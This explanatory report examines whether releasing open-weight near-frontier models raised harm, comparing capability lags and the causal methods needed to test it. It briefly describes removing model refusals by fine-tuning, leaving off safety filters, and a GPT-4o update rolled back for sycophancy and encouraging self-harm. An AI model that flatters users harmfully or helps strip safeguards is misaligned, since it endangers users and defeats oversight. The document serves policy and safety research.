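# Did harm rise after near-frontier AI models were released with open weights?

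## The time-window argument and the releases that test it

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a prompt. The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, which means the companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is a stricter term, which Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves for releases that include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the account of its training data that the formal definition of open source requires.

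Open-weight models have generally reached the level of the best closed models some months later. Many people who worry about misuse accept the time-window argument that this lag gives society time to prepare before dangerous capabilities reach users whom no company can monitor or cut off. Since July 2024, developers have published the weights of several near-frontier models, meaning models within about a year of the best closed ones. Each release is a chance to check whether harm followed.

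### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that runs a closed model can reverse a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI cannot reverse that release, and users were downloading the model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

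The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing a model from a hosting site keeps many casual users from finding it, but a motivated person can still get a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can also publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone install it.

Safeguards are also hard to keep in place. Anyone who runs the weights can leave off the filters that screen requests and replies, because those filters are separate from the model. Further training (fine-tuning) can remove the model's own refusals, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models on public sites that users have altered for this purpose.

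Some use of open-weight models can still be supervised, though. Many customers rent these models from hosting companies, which could choose to watch for abuse much as OpenAI does. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Oversight disappears completely only when users run a model on hardware they control, and the largest models need server equipment rather than a home computer.

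### Three claims in one argument

People tend to make the time-window argument in one breath. It contains three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

- Containment: while only closed models have a dangerous capability, harm from it stays limited.
- Release: once the weights of an equally capable model are public, harm rises.
- Preparation: defenders use the months in between to reduce that harm.

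The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this window "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It is the period in which cyber defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic had already based a release policy on the idea in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyber exploits on its own, only to trusted defenders. Five months later, writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described this as a head start and said that, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, comparable models had become available to everyone else.

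Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models and gain if customers come to distrust open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a warning on 17 August 2026 about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. The companies' interest does not make them wrong, but it is a good reason to rely on measurements from public bodies where these exist.

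Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, developed the idea at greater length while arguing against tight control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed in 2025 to keep misusable models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner replies that such a regime would become more invasive and less effective every year, because any fixed level of capability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce, even as training the best model gets more expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, but to keep a fixed capability out of circulation, such as the ability to help a novice attack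 a power grid, it would have to track smaller amounts of computing power each year.

On this view, a policy can realistically achieve only delay. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences. Many of these defences don't need AI, such as teaching infrastructure operators what is coming, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying open equivalents and by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner. Forecasting helps because the buffer begins once the danger is clearly foreseeable, which can be before any model fully has the capability. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for help with making known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to providing it. The time to prepare can therefore be longer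 than the lag that benchmarks measure, though Toner concedes that a new technique might shorten it by suddenly making models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made the underlying case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the damage that a given capability does at a given level of spread.

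None of the three claims is secure. Closed models contain harm only partly at best, and some harm occurs through them before an open model is released. Bengio and colleagues report, citing AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. They also report that attacks on models' safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a dispute over how much open release helps defenders prepare. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that defenders can download weights too. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and Delangue argues that systems which stop one attack can later stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of open release whom the article also quotes, calls this overstated because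 a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If Papadatos is right, a window of a few months would do little for the organisations that most need it. That would be a reason to lengthen the window or not release the weights at all.

Sceptics argue that the latest warnings should carry less weight because earlier open releases also came with warnings and little visible harm followed. Cloutier and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the past is a good guide. In their account, "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", referring to the DeepSeek model that caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's products sell. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but a model that was of little use to programmers was probably of little use to criminals who needed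 programming done. If so, the lack of visible harm after R1's release is almost no evidence of what a more capable model will do.

Other sceptics focus on the drawbacks of acting on the warnings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI poses misuse risks but argues that nuclear-style controls take an enormous toll. It adds that nuclear controls were enforceable, to the extent they were, because weapons depend on enriched uranium. This is close to Toner's own reasoning. A person could agree with all of it and still want open releases delayed by a few months.

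### Marginal risk

Both sides need to measure how much harm a particular release adds. The usual measure is marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, older open models and other tools, such as web search, already allow. This means comparing the release with what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private. Showing that a model will answer a dangerous question does not establish marginal risk if a search engine answers it as well.

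Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same definition, but add that it is complex to apply in practice and that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a substantial increase in overall risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten successive releases raises the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent over the level just before it. An assessor who compares each release with its predecessor will report a small marginal risk ten times, while attacks will have risen by 63 per cent in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

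Marginal risk also depends on which earlier models count toward the baseline. If two developers publish equally capable models a month apart, the first is counted as adding all the risk and the second almost none, though either alone would have had the same effect. A closed model counts toward the baseline only to the extent that attackers could have used it. Mythos Preview existed from April 2026, but access was limited to trusted defenders, so it did little to increase what criminals could already do. An open-weight model of similar skill could therefore have a large marginal risk even though it came later.

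### How long the window is

To measure the lag, an evaluator tests an open-weight model and a series of earlier closed models on the same tasks, finds the earliest closed model that does as well, and counts the time between the two release dates.

AISI did this for hacking skills with two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, at four levels of difficulty from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Each model had five attempts per task. The other used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long attack on its own. AISI describes one range in detail, a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path. AISI thinks this attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and each model had ten attempts at it.

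On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. V4-Pro's result on the range does not fit that estimate, because it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was itself behind the cyber frontier. The estimate therefore better describes the best open-weight model at the time than open-weight models in general.

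A separate evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, supports the shorter end. CAISI ran its own benchmarks, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. CAISI found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which makes the general lag six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software benchmark that CAISI wrote. A lag estimated from developers' own scores can therefore look months too short.

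AISI notes that its ranges are few in number and have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also notes that a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for performance, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly, and it warns against applying the result to other fields such as biology. The evidence that the gap has narrowed also depends on 2025 results that AISI has not published in detail.

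A more important limit for anyone planning defences is that the lag measures the age of the closed models that open-weight models have just matched. It doesn't predict when open-weight models will match today's closed models, which is what defenders want to know. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and AISI expressly declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

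Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general capability vary. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and gets 4.4 months from its own analysis of how long a task models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a single index of general ability for releases since 2024 and found gaps at launch of roughly two to six months, with no steady trend. The gaps in days were: 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and then 64 and 175 for two releases of late 2026. Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed laboratory finds a new technique and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and narrow the gap. On their benchmarks, open-weight models have caught up with the first closed model of each new era in half the time it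 took in the era before. If so, an average lag is a poor guide for defenders, because the window is widest just after a closed breakthrough and the next window may be half as wide.

Published figures also differ in whether they measure a model's lag at the release of its weights or at the time of writing. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model on cyber, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months. They placed it between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. Measured at the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, the gap was between four and six months, close to what AISI found for GLM-5.3's predecessor.

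### The releases

The table gives the lag at release, so far as the sources allow.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | GPT-4o, going by the date | 71 days (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | OpenAI's o1 (Bengio and colleagues) | 130 days (Raschka) |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | No single match | 6 to 10 months on cyber for open-weight models of this period (AISI) |
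| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | No single match | As for Qwen3 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No single match | As for Qwen3 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 overall, Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber (CAISI) | 6 months overall, 4 to 7 on cyber (AISI) |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | A closed model of April 2026 | 95 days (Raschka) |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on cyber (Mantell and Stewart) | 4 to 6 months on cyber |
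| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days (Raschka) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days (Raschka) |

The months up to August 2026 come from Lambert's timeline. For Llama 3.1 405B, Raschka gives a gap of 71 days but doesn't name the earlier model. Counting back from Llama's release on 23 July 2024 leads to 13 May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. For Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, the only figure is AISI's range for the period, and AISI doesn't name the models it tested.

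Some of these releases have two dates, one for the model's launch or announcement and a later one for its weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which places the model above GLM-5.2 and well below the closed frontier. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A test of the time-window argument should look for a change in harm from the date the weights are published, because until then the developer can still close accounts.

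### What each side should expect to see

If the containment and release claims are true, changes that were absent while the capability was closed should follow the release of the weights. Attacks or abuse that older open-weight models could not support should appear, investigators should trace some of them to the new model, and malicious users should gradually move from accounts that companies can close to running the model on machines outside the companies' monitoring. These changes may not appear in the first week, because someone has to remove the model's refusals, build tools around it and find the hardware. If the preparation claim is also true, there should be less damage where defenders used the window than where they did not.

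A sceptic should expect no visible change in misuse when the open weights are released. Misuse may well grow, since AI is improving and more people use it, but it would continue its existing trend or start rising faster when the closed model appeared. Investigators would still find closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools in most cases. If Delangue is right about defenders, harm might even fall.

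If harm rises little after a release, sceptics will take that as confirmation of their view. Proponents of the time-window argument can reply that the model was still too weak or that defenders had prepared. Either may be true, but if proponents choose the explanation afterwards, a lack of harm can never count against their argument. Those who say the model was too weak should have stated beforehand what level of capability would be dangerous. Those who credit preparation should show a visible difference between targets that prepared and targets that did not. If harm does rise, sceptics can always say that criminals would have managed with another model, and they should have to show that criminals could have obtained one.

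For cyberattacks, proponents of the time-window argument did state their predictions in advance. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it expected the model's abilities to spread and make highly damaging attacks much easier, and AISI told defenders in July that their window was short. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 came close to the level of ability the warnings were about, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index against 165 for Mythos Preview.

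## How to tell whether a release caused a rise in harm

If harm rises after a developer publishes a model's weights, the release caused the rise only if there would have been less harm without it. Researchers call what would have happened without the release the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so nobody can measure how much harm would have occurred that autumn if it had kept the weights private. Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual from something they can observe, such as the trend before the release or the trend in a place the release did not reach. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely that substitute matches what would have happened without the release.

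### Comparing before and after

When harm is already growing, comparing the months before a release with the months after it can show a rise even if the release had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators record 100 incidents in one month and that the count grows by 5 per cent a month for reasons unrelated to any release. The three months before a release have 100, 105 and 110 incidents, an average of 105. The three months after it have 116, 122 and 128, an average of 122, which is about 16 per cent higher.

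If the recorded rise is 20 per cent, most of it is therefore trend. Dividing 1.20 by 1.158 leaves an excess of about 4 per cent. That could easily be chance, because the ratio between two quarterly totals of this size has a standard error of about 8 per cent if incidents happen independently. The result also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. With 6 per cent monthly growth instead of 5, trend alone would produce a rise of 19 per cent. Longer windows make the plain comparison worse, since 5 per cent monthly growth produces a rise of 34 per cent between two half-years and 80 per cent between two full years.

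An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the earlier trend and projecting it past the event. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. A common form of the model is:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

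Here Yₜ is the number of incidents in month t, T is the number of months since the data began, and T₀ is the month of the event. Xₜ is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly growth before the event, β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in monthly growth afterwards. Setting β₂ and β₃ to zero gives the counterfactual.

The model assumes that harm grows by a fixed number each month. If harm grows by a percentage, a researcher should use the logarithm of the count as the outcome. Otherwise the results will show effects that do not exist. For example, suppose counts grow by 5 per cent a month and the release has no effect. If a researcher fits a straight line to one year of counts and extends it, the real counts will average 4 per cent above the line over the next three months and will be 25 per cent above it in the twelfth month.

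The smoking ban suited the method well because it had an exact start date, doctors expected any benefit to the heart to appear quickly, and 59 months of hospital records were available. Admissions for acute coronary events fell 11 per cent below the trend. But Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that Italian hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic test since 2000, which could have changed the number of recorded cases. They also say researchers must decide in advance whether to look for a jump, a change in slope, or either of these after a delay. A researcher who decides after seeing the data is likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

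In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) applied the method to crime, taking ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 as the event. They used 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses from AbuseIPDB, a site that collects them from system administrators, and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from a similar site, Chainabuse. Weekly reports of malicious addresses jumped by 1.12 million, about a quarter above the trend, and weekly scam reports jumped by 722, about three-quarters above it.

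There is reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused these jumps, because they were sudden and criminals would have needed time to learn the tool and build it into their work. AbuseIPDB's count also rises whenever more administrators connect their systems to it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier in the same month, which may have increased both scams and people's willingness to report them. Luu and Samuel found that the scam result held after adjusting for the price of Bitcoin, but they had no control series, which is a count of something similar that ChatGPT could not have affected. They acknowledge that a control series would help rule out other explanations. ChatGPT was also a closed model, so even a sound result would not show the effect of releasing open weights.

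### Comparing with a group the release did not reach

Difference-in-differences uses a second group to supply the missing trend. If the same forces drive harm in two groups and the release reaches only one of them, the change in the other group shows roughly what would have happened anyway. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) gives the formula as:

τ = (E[Y_post | D=1] − E[Y_pre | D=1]) − (E[Y_post | D=0] − E[Y_pre | D=0])

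E stands for an average, D=1 marks the exposed group, D=0 marks the comparison group, and τ is the estimated effect. Suppose monthly incidents rise from 105 to 126 in the exposed group and from 105 to 122 in the comparison group. Then τ is 21 − 17, or 4 extra incidents a month.

This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the release, an assumption known as parallel trends:

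E[Y(0)_post − Y(0)_pre | D=1] = E[Y(0)_post − Y(0)_pre | D=0]

Y(0) is the outcome without the release. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the groups can start at different levels, provided that whatever makes them different has the same influence in both periods. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out that nobody can test the assumption, because it includes what the exposed group would have done after the release date if there had been no release. It adds that researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the release. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven.

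*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further assumptions: that nobody changes their behaviour in expectation of the event (no anticipation), and that the event does not affect the comparison group through the exposed group (no spillover).

Parallel trends also depend on the scale of measurement, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out. Suppose the comparison group has half as many incidents as the exposed group and both grow by 5 per cent a month. Between the same two quarters, the monthly average rises by about 17 incidents in the exposed group and about 8 in the comparison group, so the formula gives an effect of 8 or 9 incidents a month, although the release had none. Taking logarithms removes this error, but the researcher must then assume that the two groups would have grown by equal percentages without the release.

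A study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, shows why a good comparison group matters. Weekly posts there fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but the site had been shrinking since 2016. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were sites for programmers, one Russian and one Chinese, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country. The other two were mathematics sites, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at advanced mathematics.

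Relative to these four sites, posts on Stack Overflow were down by 25 per cent after six months and by 15 per cent on average over the whole period. The researchers checked that the sites had moved together before ChatGPT, allowed for different underlying trends, and repeated the analysis on data going back to 2019. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), so the comparison sites probably lost some posts to it too. This would make the estimate too small, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25 per cent as a lower bound. Their preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), reports that the steady decline did not begin until about eight weeks after the launch.

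Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023 over privacy concerns. This allowed a different kind of test, because the block was sudden, had nothing to do with programmers' performance, and did not affect neighbouring countries. Within weeks, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had compared over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software version on a given day fell by about half for two working days.

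A year later, the same two researchers found no significant effect on overall output in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and measured output in other ways. Less experienced programmers became more productive without ChatGPT, and were about 10 per cent more likely to have recorded activity in the first two working days. The later study is more careful, with placebo tests that applied the same analysis to dates when nothing happened. But the different conclusions show how much the choice of sample and outcome can alter a result, even with a clean event and a reasonable comparison group.

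Two other studies had advantages that are hard to reproduce with open weights. *Beyond Code* (2025) used both the start and the end of the Italian ban, with France and Portugal as comparisons. An effect that appears when access stops and reverses when access returns is less likely to be a coincidence. Researchers can't run that check on open weights, because published weights can't be withdrawn. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a staggered launch, in which the petition site Change.org gave an AI tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia, who served as the comparison group. The researchers also registered their analysis in advance, which limits the freedom to choose among analyses that made the Italian results so changeable.

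### Building a comparison group from several others

Sometimes no single group resembles the exposed one closely enough. The synthetic control method combines several, giving each a weight so that the mixture follows the exposed group as closely as possible before the event:

Ŷₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ

The weights w, which are unrelated to a model's weights, are never negative and add up to one. The researcher keeps them fixed after the event and uses the mixture to estimate what would have happened without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the real series and the mixture.

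Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used the method to study two events in 2025. The US House of Representatives passed a bill against non-consensual sexual imagery on 28 April, and a large deepfake site closed a week later. On one forum, they combined sections for other kinds of pornography into a mixture that had matched the deepfake section before the vote. Afterwards, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than the mixture.

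To judge whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. Relative to the earlier fit, the deepfake section departed from its mixture more than any of the 26 other usable sections did. Ranking first out of 27 gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan they had only ten series in total, so the smallest p-value they could have obtained was 0.1, however large the effect. A study of model releases would face the same limit with only a handful of comparable crime series.

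The study also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of events close together. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as one event because they cannot tell the effects apart. On the forum described above, posts had begun to diverge in mid-March, before either event, possibly because users expected the law or because of a British compliance deadline that month.

### What goes wrong with open-weight releases

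The comparison group is the hardest thing to find. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could use Russian and Chinese websites for comparison because OpenAI controlled who had access to ChatGPT. Once weights are on a public hosting site, people in almost every country can download them on the same day. If one country blocked downloads, its hospitals and companies would still be open to attack from abroad, which breaks the no-spillover assumption. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) offers a correction for when the event also affects some of the comparison groups, but it works only if most are unaffected. If a release raises harm equally everywhere, a comparison between countries will show no effect.

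A researcher could compare types of crime instead of countries. If a new open-weight model is much better at finding software flaws, attacks through newly found flaws should rise relative to attacks with stolen passwords. But criminals can switch between methods. If ten attacks a month move from stolen passwords to software flaws, the first count falls by ten and the second rises by ten. Subtracting the first change from the second gives an effect of 20 extra attacks a month when there were none. A better comparison would be a crime that the model does not help with and that the same criminals are unlikely to take up or abandon.

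Some models, like Kimi K3, are sold as a service before their weights are released. A researcher who compares harm before and after the weights' release will count earlier harm done through the service in the "before" period, which makes the weights look safer than they were. A researcher who uses the service's launch date instead will attribute harm to the weights that the service made possible.

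Closed models and new attack tools also tend to arrive within weeks of an open release, as happened in 2026 and, earlier, with the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, and DreamBooth, a tool for teaching such a model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs, followed in September. Monthly abuse figures could not separate the effects of the two releases.

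DreamBooth works by training an image model further, so outsiders could use it on Stable Diffusion only because they had the weights. Abuse that depended on both is partly an effect of the release, so it is not obvious that a researcher should separate DreamBooth's effect from the release's. But an attack tool that works equally well with a closed model would have increased harm even if no weights had been released, and a researcher should try to remove its effect from the estimate of the harm the release caused.

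Criminals may also take months to adopt a new model. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) followed discussions on cybercrime forums and found that discussion of several AI topics changed after ChatGPT's launch, around the time Claude 2, Llama 1 and Google's Bard came out. Discussion of AI image generation stayed steady despite new models. Forum discussion is only a rough guide to what criminals do, and so many models came out close together that nobody can tell which of them caused the changes. The longer researchers wait for an effect to appear, the more time errors in their assumed trend have to build up. If harm is growing by 6 per cent a month and they assume 5, harm after a year will be about 12 per cent above their forecast even if the release had no effect.

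Finally, investigators may look harder after a release, particularly when companies and governments have just issued warnings about it. If they detect 20 of every 100 attacks before the release and 24 of every 100 afterwards, recorded attacks will rise by 20 per cent even if the real number stays the same. A comparison group helps only if investigators increase their efforts equally for both groups, which is unlikely when the warnings are about AI. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-enabled crime is remain limited, so there is seldom an independent figure to check recorded attacks against.

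These problems can bias an estimate in either direction, and a researcher cannot assume that they cancel out. An existing upward trend, other releases in the same weeks and closer investigation tend to make a release look more harmful than it was. Worldwide access, an earlier paid service and slow adoption tend to hide harm that it caused.

### Open weights or a cheap hosted service

Developers of open-weight models often run the models themselves and sell access, sometimes cheaply. A criminal who uses that service is in much the same position as one who uses a closed model, because the developer can monitor requests and close the account. If a developer does this badly, the resulting harm comes from a cheap, poorly supervised service and would have happened even if the developer had never published the weights.

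There are therefore two possible counterfactuals, one in which the developer sells access but keeps the weights private, and one in which it releases nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there would be 100 attacks a month without the model, 112 if the developer only sold access, and 115 if it also published the weights. The model adds 15 attacks, of which open weights account for 3. Attributing all 15 to open weights overstates their effect fivefold. The time-window argument is about the 3 attacks that open weights add.

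| How the criminal ran the model | Would private weights have prevented this use? |
|---|---|
| On hardware the criminal controlled | Yes |
| Through another company that hosts the weights | Yes, although that company could also have closed the account |
| Through the developer's own website or paid service | No |
| Unknown | Impossible to say |

A criminal who couldn't use one model might have turned to another, so preventing a particular use would not necessarily have prevented the crime. The table shows which cases can count as evidence about open weights. If an investigator reports only that an attacker "used DeepSeek", the case has to go in the last row.

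Harm is easiest to trace to a release when it relies on something Casper and colleagues identify as distinctive about open weights, such as the ability to train away a model's refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 1,643 applications on GitHub built on models altered in this way, and classed 25 per cent of them as explicitly malicious. People had also repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, which makes the altered versions harder to remove. These applications depend on someone having had the weights to alter, so they are the right kind of evidence. But the count doesn't show how many people were harmed, how many used the applications, or how many of those users would otherwise have found a way round a closed model's safeguards.

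### The closest existing study

No published study appears to have used the release date of an open-weight model to estimate the model's effect on crime, abuse or cyberattacks. Kamachee and colleagues document a surge in sexual deepfakes after Stable Diffusion's release, but they do not estimate how many there would have been without it.

The closest study measures research activity rather than harm. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examined Meta's release of its language model LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023. It compared the weekly GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model papers with that of about 4,800 contributors to popular projects unrelated to AI. Activity among the language-model researchers fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, then climbed for several weeks. Habibi estimates the total increase at 40 to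 140 per cent, depending on the method and the length of the period studied.

That range is wide, and the study had several of the problems described above. The language-model researchers were already becoming more active relative to the comparison group before the release. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so Habibi repeated the analysis using only the first 17 days after LLaMA's release. The increase was smaller but still significant. He had no direct record of who used LLaMA, and he says that this gap and the general surge in AI research at the time make causal claims difficult. A study of crime would have all of these problems and a much worse outcome measure, because criminals try to leave no record, whereas GitHub records almost everything its users do in public.

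Habibi also found that developers were less likely to publish a model's weights when it was further ahead of the best open model. Among 86 models, a ten-point lead on a 100-point knowledge test was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of publication. Developers have tended to release weights when similar ones were already public, which is when a release adds least. Even a perfect study of past releases might therefore underestimate the effect of publishing a model far ahead of its open rivals.

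### The data a better study would need

Investigators would have to record, for each incident, which model the attacker used, whether the attacker had altered it, and how it was run. Developers and hosting companies could supply some of this from their own records, along with the number of malicious users they removed each week. If criminals were moving from closed services to their own hardware, removals should fall after a release while attacks continued. Removals could also fall because a company had stopped looking for malicious users, so each company would need to publish how many accounts it reviewed.

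Researchers should record when each attack happened, since investigators may not discover it until months later. Their data should start at least a year before the release and distinguish between types of crime. Recorded incidents can rise because investigators are looking harder, even if crime hasn't increased, so some of the data should come from monitoring that stays constant. Researchers could use honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks, if they kept the same number running in the same way throughout.

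The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre licenses the forum data behind *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* to academic researchers, who could check whether discussion of self-hosting and altered models increases after the weights of a strong model come out, and whether it increases more than discussion of closed models. This would measure interest, not harm, but it would test one step in the argument that a release caused a rise in harm.

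Developers could help by publishing weights well after they start selling access to the model, on a date they announce to researchers in advance. A gap of three months would allow time for any effect of paid access to appear before the weights came out. Before the release, researchers could register which crimes they expected to rise, by what date, and which they expected to stay the same.

Even then, only a large effect would be detectable from a single release. With about 100 incidents a month and three months of data both before and after the release, a rise would have to reach roughly 15 per cent above trend to be distinguishable from chance, and that assumes the trend is known exactly. Combining ten well-separated releases would lower the threshold to about 5 per cent, but recent releases have been too close together. Five of the ten near-frontier models listed earlier came out between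 June and the start of December 2026, so the months after one release often overlapped with the months before the next.

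## What tests show the released models could do

The lack of a rise in attacks after a release counts against the time-window argument only if the model could have helped criminals do something dangerous that they couldn't already do. Interpreting any count of attacks therefore requires first looking at how each model performed in tests.

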